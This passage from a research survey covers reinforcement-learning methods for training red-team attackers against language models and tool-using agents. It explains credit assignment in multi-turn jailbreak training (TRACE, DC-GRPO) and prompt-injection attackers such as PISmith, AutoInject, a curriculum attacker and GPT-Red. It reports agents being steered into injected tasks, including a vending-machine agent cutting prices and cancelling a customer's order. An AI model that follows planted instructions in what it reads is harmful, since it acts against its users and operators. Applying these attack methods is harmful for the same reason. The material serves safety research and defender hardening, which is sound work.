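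## May to July 2026: dividing credit among turns

Giving every turn of a successful conversation the same credit is reasonable if every turn helped. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Not All Turns Matter*. They took finished conversations, replaced one exchange before the last turn with a line stating that a round of dialogue had been left out, and had the target answer the attacker's unchanged last message again.

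In successful conversations, 47.1% of the earlier turns were necessary, because the new reply was safe without them. The other 52.9% were redundant. In failed conversations, 94.1% of the removals made no difference. The other 5.9% turned a failure into a success, so the removed turns had been keeping the attack from succeeding.

### What removing a turn can show

The test misses the contribution of turns that can replace each other. If a tutor shows a pupil the same diagram twice, removing either showing changes nothing, so both look redundant even if the pupil needed to see it once. Masking single words has the same problem. The figure of 52.9% may therefore overstate how much of a conversation the attacker could drop. Removing all the redundant turns at once would test this. Shapley values would also help, and they take less computation for turns than for words. A conversation with four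 earlier turns has 16 combinations of those turns, including the original, so exact values would take 15 new replies, while single removals take four.

The test also misses what the attacker learned during the conversation. Suppose a tutor's first question reveals that a pupil adds the denominators of fractions, and the tutor's last message explains why that is wrong. If the question is removed but the explanation stays, the pupil may still understand, so the question looks redundant even though the tutor needed it to know what to explain.

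According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a causal estimate of a turn's contribution would require returning to the state just before the turn, replacing the turn with a specified alternative, and letting both versions continue under the same policy. He et al. instead replace the turn with a gap and don't let the attacker rewrite its last message. They call the result an approximate proxy for the turn's contribution.

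*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) comes closer to that standard, for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. It resamples one turn and lets the agent continue, reusing the original random numbers for the later turns. The agent then tends to write the same words wherever its word probabilities are nearly the same in both versions, so a different outcome is less likely to be due to luck. In red-teaming, the attacker's later messages could likewise change in response to the new turn. But researchers can fix the random numbers only for models they run themselves, which rules out most commercial targets.

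He and colleagues limited the noise in another way, by having the target always choose its most likely next token. The target should then give nearly the same reply whenever it is given the same conversation. Deployed chatbots, however, usually choose tokens with some randomness. If removing a turn lowers the chance of a harmful reply from 60% to 40%, a single new reply generated without that turn can make the turn look either necessary or redundant.

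### TRACE: different rules for success and failure

He and colleagues built a training method on this test and named it TRACE. It starts from the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ that multi-turn GRPO gives to the whole of conversation $i$, and adjusts it for each turn $t$:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i - p_{i,t}.$$

The multipliers $m_{i,t}$ average 1 over the conversation, so they move credit between turns without changing the total. The penalty $p_{i,t}$ applies when the target refuses, and is heavier early in the conversation.

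After a success, TRACE gives a turn a larger multiplier if removing it lowered the harm score of the last reply more than removing other turns did. The last turn always keeps a multiplier of 1. In a three-turn conversation, that leaves two removable turns, and TRACE rescales their effects to the same distance above and below the average, whatever their size. Drops of 0.02 and 0.01 therefore lead to the same multipliers as drops of 0.9 and 0, roughly 1.3 and 0.7. Two nearly redundant turns can thus be weighted as differently as a decisive turn and a useless one, and even the useless turn keeps most of its credit.

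Removing a message from a failed conversation reveals little, because it almost never changes the outcome. TRACE instead compares each message with the usual course of successful conversations against the same target, taken from an earlier training run. Successful attackers mostly began with harmless messages and became more explicit later. Failed attackers were often too explicit at the start, or drifted into harmless conversation after the target responded with warnings. TRACE assigns more blame to messages that depart from the usual course, either in how harmful they are at that stage or in how far they stray from the original request.

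Suppose 80% of successful lessons open with an easy question, 10% with a medium one and 10% with a hard one. TRACE's threshold is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.66. An easy opening gets no penalty because its share, 0.8, is above the threshold. A hard opening has a share of 0.1, so its penalty is the shortfall of 0.56.

This rule relies on correlation. An opening may be rare in successful attacks because it fails or because attackers seldom try it, and the rule penalizes it equally in both cases. It therefore discourages approaches that the earlier attackers hadn't discovered. He and colleagues list more varied strategies as a goal for future work.

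The refusal penalty raised success on the target used in training but made the attacker worse at attacking other models. An attacker trained against Gemma 3-27B without the penalty succeeded on 70.2% of requests against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while one trained with the penalty succeeded on 31.2%.

### DC-GRPO: splitting the return

In July 2026, Park and colleagues took a simpler approach that needs no extra replies from the target. Their method, decomposed credit GRPO or DC-GRPO, has a judge score every reply, so each turn has its own reward $r_{i,t}$. The return from turn $t$ onward is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next turn:

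$$R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma R_{i,t+1}.$$

The averages over a group of conversations about the same request obey the same rule. If $\mu_t^r$ is the average reward at turn $t$ and $\mu_t^R$ the average return, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$R_{i,t}-\mu_t^R = \big(r_{i,t}-\mu_t^r\big) + \gamma\big(R_{i,t+1}-\mu_{t+1}^R\big).$$

The first bracket compares the immediate result of the turn with the group's average, and the second does the same for everything that follows. Dividing each by its standard deviation over the group, $\sigma_t^r$ or $\sigma_{t+1}^R$, gives the immediate credit $I_{i,t}$ and the future credit $F_{i,t}$. Park and colleagues combine them in two ways. The static version fixes the weight on future credit at a chosen number $\alpha$:

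$$\hat{A}^{\text{static}}_{i,t} = I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}.$$

The dynamic version divides the whole difference $R_{i,t}-\mu_t^R$ by the standard deviation of the remaining return, $\sigma_t^R$, so the group sets the weights:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{dynamic}}_{i,t} = \frac{\gamma\,\sigma_{t+1}^R\,F_{i,t} + \sigma_t^r\,I_{i,t}}{\sigma_t^R}.$$

Here, the part that varies more across the group gets more weight. At the last turn nothing follows, so both versions reduce to $I_{i,t}$.

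The table applies these formulas to four invented two-turn lessons in which a pupil's answers earn marks from 0 to 1. Both $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are 1.

| Lesson | Marks | Equal credit, both turns | Turn 1, static | Turn 1, dynamic | Turn 2, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, then 1 | +0.34 | 0 | +0.34 | +1 |
| B | 0, then 0 | −1.37 | −2 | −1.37 | −1 |
| C | 0.6, then 0 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | −1 |
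| D | 0.6, then 1 | +1.37 | +2 | +1.37 | +1 |

Equal credit is based on each lesson's total mark, which is 1, 0, 0.6 and 1.6 for lessons A to D. The second turns of A and D both earned a full mark, yet D's gets four times as much credit because D had already earned 0.6 on its first turn. Turn-level credit treats the two second turns alike, since a second turn can affect only the second mark. For the first turns, the static version counts both marks equally, so A and C tie. The dynamic version puts A ahead because the second marks varied more than the first.

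Park and colleagues prove that equal credit always contains this kind of error. The equal credit for any turn is the sum of a term for earlier rewards and a rescaled version of the dynamic credit. In lesson C, the good first mark adds 0.51 to the second turn's credit and the failure that followed subtracts 0.86, leaving −0.34.

But this error is mostly noise. A message can't change marks that the pupil has already earned, so the extra credit doesn't favour any message when averaged over many samples from the same point in a lesson. Removing it should make learning faster and steadier, but with enough data, equal credit could still lead to much the same policy.

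DC-GRPO also leaves earlier rewards out of a turn's credit, but earlier turns can still affect that credit. In lesson D, the second turn gets +1 even though it may have worked only because the first had prepared the pupil. An advantage should compare turns taken from the same starting point, but the four second turns follow different first turns. A fairer test would try several second turns after the same first one, as DialTree's branches do, or use a critic to estimate how promising the lesson already was before the second turn.

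The method also needs a meaningful score at every turn. If the judge scores only the last reply and $\gamma$ is 1, every turn has the same remaining return, and the dynamic version gives the same credit as equal broadcasting. Other work tries to derive turn-level credit from the final result alone. *TreeHCA* (2026), for example, scores an agent's intermediate turns by how their continuations end.

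### TRACE's results

He and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and allowed it one attempt of up to five turns per request. The HarmBench classifier supplied the reward and judged success. Averaged over three targets and three sets of requests, the best version of TRACE succeeded on 87.1% of requests, compared with 70.0% for TROJail.

Ordinary GRPO with equal credit is a better baseline than TROJail for measuring what turn credit adds, because GRPO did slightly better in the same experiments. The 87.1% comes from an attacker trained against two targets at once, so the version trained against one target at a time allows a closer comparison.

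| Training signal | Average success |
|---|---|
| Equal credit | 72.4% |
| Adding credit by removal after successes | 77.5% |
| Adding penalties for unusual turns after failures | 81.6% |
| Adding the refusal penalty | 85.0% |

The removal test therefore accounts for about five of the 12.6 points, and the rest came from rules based on refusals and on what successful conversations usually look like. The test added 7.5 points on GPT-oss-20B, 6.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues calculated error margins for the comparison with TROJail, but these don't cover differences between training runs, which were large for DialTree.

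TRACE kept its lead over the published methods when other judges scored the replies, so the lead is unlikely to come entirely from exploiting the HarmBench classifier. With GPT-4o as judge, the single-target version reached 80.7%, compared with 67.4% for Siren, the best of the earlier trained attackers on that measure. The outside judges did not score the equal-credit version, so the evidence for the five-point gain from removals still comes only from the judge that supplied the reward.

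TRACE needed few extra target replies. During training against GPT-oss-20B, it averaged 3.16 target replies per conversation, compared with 3.08 for ordinary GRPO. TRACE runs removals only on successful conversations of at least three turns, and as the attacker improved, many of its successes were shorter than that.

TRACE also uses a judge to stop the conversation once a reply's harm score crosses a threshold. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEMA-Auto* that this inflates success rates, because a conversation can end on any reply the judge misreads. Their attacker chooses when to stop, and a separate judge then scores only the last reply. They retrained TRACE as a baseline and report beating it, although they reward the attack with a single score for the whole conversation. This shows that an attacker can be strong without turn credit, but it doesn't isolate its effect, because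 they also gave their attacker a preparatory stage of training and trained it separately on when to stop.

### DC-GRPO's results

Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker against Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on four targets with three sets of requests. They used Qwen3Guard to compute the reward and the HarmBench classifier to judge success. With three attempts of up to five turns per request, the average success rate was 98.26% for the dynamic version and 97.88% for the static one, compared with 86.58% for SEMA and 86.23% for TROJail.

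The comparison gives DC-GRPO an advantage because SEMA and TROJail used an older 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker. Park and colleagues also rebuilt SEMA with a different reward model and took TROJail's figures from its paper. When they trained DC-GRPO on the older attacker, the dynamic version averaged 89.1% and the static one 92.9% (calculated from the published rates). This reduces the lead over SEMA from about 12 points to 2.5 for the dynamic version and 6.3 for the static one.

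A more controlled experiment used the same attacker and changed only the credit, giving every turn the same amount based on the judge's score for the last reply. With three attempts, this uniform credit came within about 1.3 points of the static version, and on Llama it slightly beat the dynamic version. The difference was clearer with a single attempt. These rates average the three sets of requests.

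| Target | Last-reply credit for every turn | Turn credit, static | Turn credit, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6% | 75.3% | 81.7% |

Turn credit helped a little on Llama, made almost no difference on Qwen and Mistral, and helped a lot on Gemma. TROJail's turn rewards had also made the largest difference on Gemma. Park and colleagues repeated the evaluation five times, but the reported spread again does not measure how much a newly trained attacker's results would differ.

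The experiment doesn't directly test their proof either. The proof concerns giving every turn equal credit based on the total of all rewards, which lets earlier rewards affect the credit given to later turns. The alternative in the experiment uses only the last reply's score, which contains no earlier rewards, so it can't cause that error. DC-GRPO also rewards a harmful reply at any turn, which is how the test counts success, while the alternative rewards only the last reply. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on something closer to the test.

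When Park and colleagues counted only the last reply, the dynamic version's lead over SEMA on Llama shrank to 0.3 points (71.4% against 71.1%). It still led on the other targets, averaging 57.2% against 43.9%. A control that gave every turn the sum of all the rewards would separate the effect of the choice of aim from that of the division of credit.

DC-GRPO's successes also came early. In successful attacks on Llama, the first harmful reply arrived after 1.43 turns on average. Since the other successes took at least two turns, at least 57% must have needed only one message. Training conversations ran for all five turns, so an early success could keep earning reward until the end. Early success is efficient for an attacker, but it makes the experiment a weak test of assigning credit for long preparation.

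The strongest evidence for crediting a message for what follows comes from varying $\alpha$ in the static version. With $\alpha = 0$, each turn gets credit only for its own reply. This gave 90.6% on Llama with three attempts, compared with 95.9% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 97.3% for $\alpha = 1$. Future credit therefore helped, even though the conversations often succeeded early.

The choice of training target can matter far more than how the method divides credit. The same attackers did poorly on GPT-oss-20B, where the dynamic version averaged about 14% and the version without future credit about 29%. Training directly against GPT-oss-20B raised success to between 88% and 96%, depending on the settings, and those attackers still did very well on the four easier targets. Similarly, He and colleagues found that an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42% on two other targets, while one trained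 on GPT-oss-20B averaged 72%.

### Training safer targets

A developer can use the same removals to find where a conversation began to go wrong. Much safety training teaches a model to refuse when it is about to produce something harmful, but by then the attacker has already set up the context. He et al. used TRACE to look for earlier turns that seem harmless on their own but are necessary for the attack.

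They ran their attacker on 5,000 harmful requests and got 4,464 successful conversations. By removing turns from these conversations, they identified 2,528 earlier turns that were necessary for success. From this data they built about 7,000 pairs, each containing the target's original reply and a safer one. For turns that looked harmless but supported a later success, the safer reply still answered the question, but more narrowly and with a warning about misuse. For openly harmful turns, it refused and offered a safe alternative. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the safer replies.

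The table compares the result with two earlier safety-training datasets, SafeMT and MUSE-D. The second column gives the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks, and the last two give accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Attack success | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 62.2% | 86.5% | 34.2% |
| SafeMT | 13.6% | 81.0% | 32.6% |
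| MUSE-D | 29.3% | 82.5% | 32.8% |
| TRACE, openly harmful turns only | 9.6% | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| TRACE, both kinds of turn | 9.0% | 84.5% | 35.6% |

The full method gave the lowest attack success rate and lost less accuracy in mathematics than the two earlier approaches. But including the turns that only removal can find added little to safety, preventing three more successful attacks out of 477 attempts. Most of the openly harmful examples are the last turns of successful conversations, which a developer can find without credit assignment. The early turns may have done more to keep the model useful, although the gain of a few points on the science questions could be due to chance.

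One of the three attacks was TRACE itself. That attacker was probably trained only against the original model, so one trained against the safer model might do better. The evaluation of an unrelated defence, also named *TRACE* (2026), shows how much this can matter. It used attacks that adapt to each newly trained model, and on Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven rival defences left the model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than before. Those defences were trained on single-turn examples, so the result may not carry over to He and colleagues' data.

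### Does turn credit replace a strategy policy?

A separate strategy policy, which chooses an approach for each turn, was supposed to make credit assignment easier because a conversation contains far fewer of these choices than tokens. Assigning credit to whole turns offers much of that benefit within a single policy, because a five-turn conversation has only five turns to compare.

Comparing turns has brought only modest gains so far. TRACE's removals added about five points over equal credit, DC-GRPO added about four with a single attempt, and TROJail's turn rewards had also added about five. Equal credit seems to do only moderate harm in conversations this short, so a strategy policy could gain little from better credit assignment alone. The benefit could be larger in longer conversations, which Park and colleagues did not fully test.

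Both methods can make an attacker repeat whatever already works, and better credit assignment doesn't make it try something new. Park and colleagues tested an optional bonus for messages that differ from the rest of the group. The bonus increased variety but slightly lowered the success rate, from 97.3% to 96.0% on Llama with the static version. A strategy policy could provide variety more directly by choosing among different approaches, so exploration is now a better reason to have one than credit assignment.

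Turn credit could also help train a strategy policy. In Belaire and colleagues' attacker, each guide lasts one turn, so the turn's credit is a natural signal for the guide, although it also depends on how the turn is worded.

Trying several messages for the same guide would help to separate the effect of the guide from the effect of the wording. Suppose a tutor reaches the same point in six lessons and tries three messages that use a picture and three that restate the rule. In this invented example, the picture lessons go on to earn 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule lessons 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The averages of 0.6 and 0.3 compare the guides, and the differences within each set compare the wordings. For an attacker, each comparison would require the target to answer six continuations, or many more if the results were noisy.

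*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both responses and tokens when training agents for interactive tasks unrelated to red-teaming. Its critic estimates one value for each complete response and another for the tokens within it, and training combines the two. *VETTA*, like ArCHer, trains a single policy, but a designer could use the response-level credit to train a strategy policy and the token-level credit to train an utterance policy.

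*SEMA-Auto* offers some evidence that a high-level choice may need its own training signal. Before writing each message after the first, its attacker decides whether to continue or stop. When Feng and colleagues trained this decision with the same reward as the messages, the attacker soon learned either always to stop or never to stop, and didn't recover. Rewards aimed at the decision didn't help, because they can't reinforce a choice that the attacker no longer makes. It learned to stop at sensible times only when the researchers taught it the correct decision directly, based on whether the last reply had fulfilled the request. Choosing an approach is harder to teach this way, because no single reply shows which approach would have been correct.

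## 2026: training attackers against tool-using agents

The attackers described so far try to make a model write something harmful. A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, so it can also do something harmful, such as deleting a file or sending private data to a stranger. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes a structured request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries it out, and the result enters the model's context before its next decision.

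Indirect prompt injection exploits the last step of that cycle. The attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the agent may follow it instead of the user's request. (In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's instructions.) The attacker can request anything the user didn't want. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a reply in a different language. A guard model will miss many such failures, because an action such as sending an ordinary email can be wrong only because the attacker requested it.

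### One message, many steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room, and an attacker has added a note to the room's calendar entry with an instruction to turn the entry blue. The agent reads the entry, compares three colleagues' schedules and books the room. It may not be clear until the end whether the note worked. The attacker wrote the note once and controlled nothing else the agent read.

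In a dialogue, several attacker messages share the credit for a late success. Here the attacker sends only one message, so at the message level the problem is a contextual bandit, as it was for SEMA's prewritten scripts. The agent's later steps, however many, are part of the environment's response. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes OpenAI as saying its trained attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting "tens (or even hundreds) of steps".

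Long tasks still make training harder, because each attempt takes longer and can fail in more places. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers by reinforcement learning and tested them on InjecAgent, which tests a single decision, and AgentDojo, where the agent carries out whole tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and chat systems. An attack on AgentDojo succeeds only if the agent picks the right tool and fills in the right details, such as the recipient and the amount. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, single attempts succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. Adding more varied training tasks raised the AgentDojo figure to 52%, so narrow training explains part of the gap.

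### A clear result but no milestones

AgentDojo checks whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated environment. For example, an attack meant to steal money succeeds if the money has gone to the attacker's account. This avoids much of the uncertainty of language-model judges, since a reply that merely sounds compliant does not count as a success.

However, a program checks only the rule it contains. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at OpenAI that exploited ambiguous rules. One rule forbade Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. The environment can also be too simple. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, kept asking for clarification before it acted, but AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately, so the test couldn't show what would have happened after a user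 answered.

A check on the end state also doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures. If the calendar entry isn't blue, the check doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the note, rejected it or coloured the wrong entry. A designer could reward milestones, for example by giving the attacker 0.2 if the agent mentions the note. But the attacker would get the same reward if the agent mentioned the note to warn the user. A milestone is useful only if reaching it makes success more likely, which is harder to verify than success itself.

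Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, extract a signal from failures by comparing them. Their system, AutoInject, keeps the best text it has found so far. A language model reads each new text and estimates the probability that it would work better than the current best. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}},$$

where $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the injected task, $r^{\text{util}}$ whether it also finished the user's task, and $r^{\text{pref}}$ is the estimated probability. The other symbols are weights, so $\gamma$ is not a discount factor here.

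Suppose four texts all fail, the user's task goes equally well each time, and the comparison scores are 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 (invented numbers). Every advantage would be zero without the comparisons, but GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the tiny standard deviation, which gives the first text an advantage of +1.41. The weight $\gamma$ cancels out in this division. Until an attack succeeds, training therefore depends heavily on another model's estimates of what might persuade the target, even when that model scores the texts almost equally.

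The guesses helped mainly on the harder of two targets. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and injected task.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison reward | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

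The last version samples texts from an untrained model and keeps the best, and this was nearly enough on GPT-4.1-nano. The environment determines success, so a poor comparison model could waste training but could not add false successes to these figures.

Some goals have no ready-made way to check success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a scoring guide for each goal and another to apply it during training. At test time, separate detectors judge success on goals held out of training. The trained attackers beat the untrained one on these goals too, which they could not have done merely by exploiting mistakes made by the model that scored them in training.

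### When every attempt fails

*PISmith* also examined what happens when successes are rare. Against an open model trained to resist injections, standard GRPO reinforced the few texts that happened to work, and the attacker's output became repetitive before it had found a reliable approach. While successes are scarce, PISmith encourages more varied output and gives each success extra weight. Averaged over 13 sets of non-agent tasks, single attempts succeeded 5% of the time with standard GRPO, 9% with only the extra weight, 57% with only the encouragement of variety, and 87% with both. Encouraging variety mattered more, but the extra weight helped considerably once the attacker was exploring.

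Neither remedy works unless there is a success to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call this the cold-start problem. They call a group informative if it contains both a success and a failure, because GRPO learns nothing from any other. If each of $K$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of an informative group is

$$1 - s^K - (1-s)^K.$$

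The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that all attempts succeed and that all attempts fail. With $s = 0.5$ and $K = 8$, over 99% of groups are informative. With $s = 0.001$, only about 0.8% are. If $s$ is zero, no group is informative, regardless of its size.

*Climbing the Hill* uses a curriculum of targets. The attacker first trains against a model it can sometimes beat, then against more resistant ones, with the same tasks and training method throughout. Before each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker and check that it occasionally succeeds against the next target.

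They tested this on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. The final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra, both from OpenAI. The table gives success rates within ten attempts per case.

| Training | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the final target | 0% | 0% |
| After one much weaker target | 1.4% | Not reported |
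| After one better-chosen target | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| Full curriculum, ending with Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

With a single attempt, the full curriculum reached 69.6% and 18.3%. These averages include the software tasks used for training. On the other two kinds of task, the ten-attempt rates were about 93% and 39% (calculated from the published results), so most of the gain carried over to them. The full curriculum also involved more training than the direct runs, although extra training helps little when there is nothing to reinforce.

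A very low initial success rate was enough for the attacker to learn. Before the Terra stage, the attacker that had trained on only one earlier target failed in all 1,800 attempts on the training tasks. After the intermediate stage, 1.9% of attempts succeeded, on about 11 of the 180 tasks. If those 11 tasks were equally easy and the rest impossible, about 6% of groups of eight would be informative, compared with the 14% that the formula gives when every task has a 1.9% success rate. *Climbing the Hill* therefore defines the probability that a group is informative as an average over tasks, each with its own $s$.

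### What carried over to other targets

The attacker trained against Terra also worked against six models it had not trained against. Its success rate on AgentDyn within ten attempts was 95.4% against DeepSeek-v4-flash, 87.1% against a Qwen model with a specialised injection defence, 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, 22.3% against GLM-5.3-flash and 21.8% against Gemini-3.6-flash. The untrained attacker scored zero on five of them and 0.2% on the sixth. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the success rate against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%, and against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which was not used in training, from 22.0% to 73.9%.

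Attack success dropped more when the attackers moved to another benchmark. On AgentDojo, the attacker trained against targets up to Luna succeeded on 72.5% of cases against Luna, and the one trained up to Terra succeeded on 29.9% against Terra. Longer reasoning made the target only slightly more resistant. On AgentDyn, Terra's failure rate fell from 48.4% at low reasoning effort to 43.6% at high effort.

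### GPT-Red

The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* has 4 billion parameters. OpenAI's approach uses much more computing power. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to test the company's browser agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, extends the idea to many kinds of agent. It started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model.

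GPT-Red learns by self-play, which means that the attacker and its targets train against each other. Wallace and colleagues call a target the defender. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system selects a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the planted text.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft, within a limited number of queries.
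3. The attacker submits one final text. The system discards the trial runs and gives no reward if the text breaks the rules of the exercise.
4. The defender resumes its task with the final text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

Requiring the defender to finish the task prevents it from becoming safe by ignoring everything it reads. The attacker's useful intermediate trials get credit only through the final text, as an opening message does in multi-turn GRPO.

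OpenAI already had many tasks for training its models to browse, handle email, call functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues turn these into red-teaming environments by pausing the defender mid-task and letting the attacker edit one tool response or a few unimportant files. The range of environments can therefore grow with the range of OpenAI's training tasks. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did during a trial and the defender's token probabilities, information that an outsider attacking a commercial product would often lack.

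Repeated queries help an attacker even without training. In one experiment, an attacker with frozen weights that could study each result before its next try succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent tries, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The first attacker was therefore adapting within its context.

The number of defenders also affected which attacks the attacker learned. In early runs with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker had in 2022. An early version of GPT-Red that trained against nine different defenders learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model, and the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others.

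### How well GPT-Red attacks

The main comparison used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people attacked agents. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it could not query the defender, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

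GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 attacker both attempted ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Each ran only three times, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise in. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real system: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a costly new item and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This was only one system, but the result shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real target.

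### Training defenders on the attacks

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. When GPT-Red attacked each model in a copy of the competition setting, its success rate fell with each generation and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Resistance was lower, between just over 50% and 89%, for attacks and task types held out of training.

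These models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its attacks. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence in a smaller experiment, where they trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker with query access, or an attacker that was learning at the same time. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct injections absent from its training.

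*Climbing the Hill* provides an outside test of the GPT-5.6 family. Its attacker succeeded on only 7.3% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most resistant member. But the researchers could not afford to train against Sol, and training had raised the success rate on Terra from a similarly low starting point to 45.0%. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI's claim of six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a direct-injection benchmark also concerns Sol. The high success rates on Luna and Terra suggest that resistance varies widely within one family, and that a model that resists one attacker may not resist another that has trained against it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

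### Strategy without a strategy policy

PISmith, AutoInject, the curriculum attacker and GPT-Red each train a single model, with no separate policy for choosing an approach, but strategic behaviour still appeared. *Climbing the Hill* closely examines one case in which the attacker trained on the weakest target openly told the agent to abandon the user's task, while attackers trained on more resistant targets presented the injected task as part of what the user wanted. None of these attackers was given a list of approaches or tested drafts on the target first. One case can't show how general the change was, but it suggests that a harder target can lead a single policy to a different strategy.

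GPT-Red's strategy is more elaborate. It writes programs to test many variants at once, and in one exercise it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values, which no single query could have done. In the coding-agent test, it also chose which scenario to attack next, the kind of higher-level choice that RedTWIZ made with a bandit, and applied lessons from one scenario to another.

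GPT-Red's reasoning might count as a strategy level, but the same weights produce the reasoning and the attack, as in DialTree. Search clearly contributes a lot, because query access greatly improved GPT-5.5 with no further training, and reinforcement learning added to that improvement. The results can't show whether hierarchy would add anything more, because there is no comparison with a version that has a separate strategy policy and the same computing budget.

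*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for making strategies explicit. Its attacker, SAVOR, may get only one attempt against an unknown agent, so it learns general strategies from the outcomes of earlier attacks. SAVOR beat the same form of injection without strategy learning by 23.1 points on one benchmark and 28.6 on another, where records of the agent's tool use confirmed each success. It beat the strongest earlier attack by a smaller margin of 2.5 to 11.8 points. The large gains over injection without strategy learning show that learned strategies can help, but they don't show that a second trained policy is necessary.

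A strategy policy might ease the cold-start problem, but it could easily fail if it chooses among familiar approaches. In *Climbing the Hill*, the standard injection supplied with AgentDyn never worked on five of the six new models. A fairer test would combine the policy with a curriculum of targets, particularly in conversations, where the attacker can change its approach after each reply. GPT-Red has so far had less training on multi-turn attacks, and Wallace and colleagues plan to expand it.

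## 2026: can two-level training reach distant rewards?

Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a guard model can give every utterance a meaningful harm score, which may not hold for tasks in general. They call hierarchical learning for agents with sparse rewards "under-addressed". Attacks on tool-using agents often have sparse rewards.

### What depends on the harm score

Suppose the attacker wants an agent to turn a calendar entry blue, and a program returns 1 if the entry is blue at the end and 0 otherwise. If a guard model classifies every message along the way as harmless, Belaire and colleagues' attacker would lose much of its training signal.

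The token rewards would suffer most. They come from blanking words after the fact, which can't change the colour of the entry. The outcome is therefore the same in both scores and cancels, which leaves

$$r(\tau_i) = J(g_t, a_t) - J(g_t, a_t - \tau_i)$$

for a single mask. This is the word's contribution to the similarity between message and guide, so training would teach the utterance policy to imitate the guide whether or not the attack worked. Rerunning a 40-step task for each of 15 masks would avoid this, but at a cost of 600 extra steps for one message.

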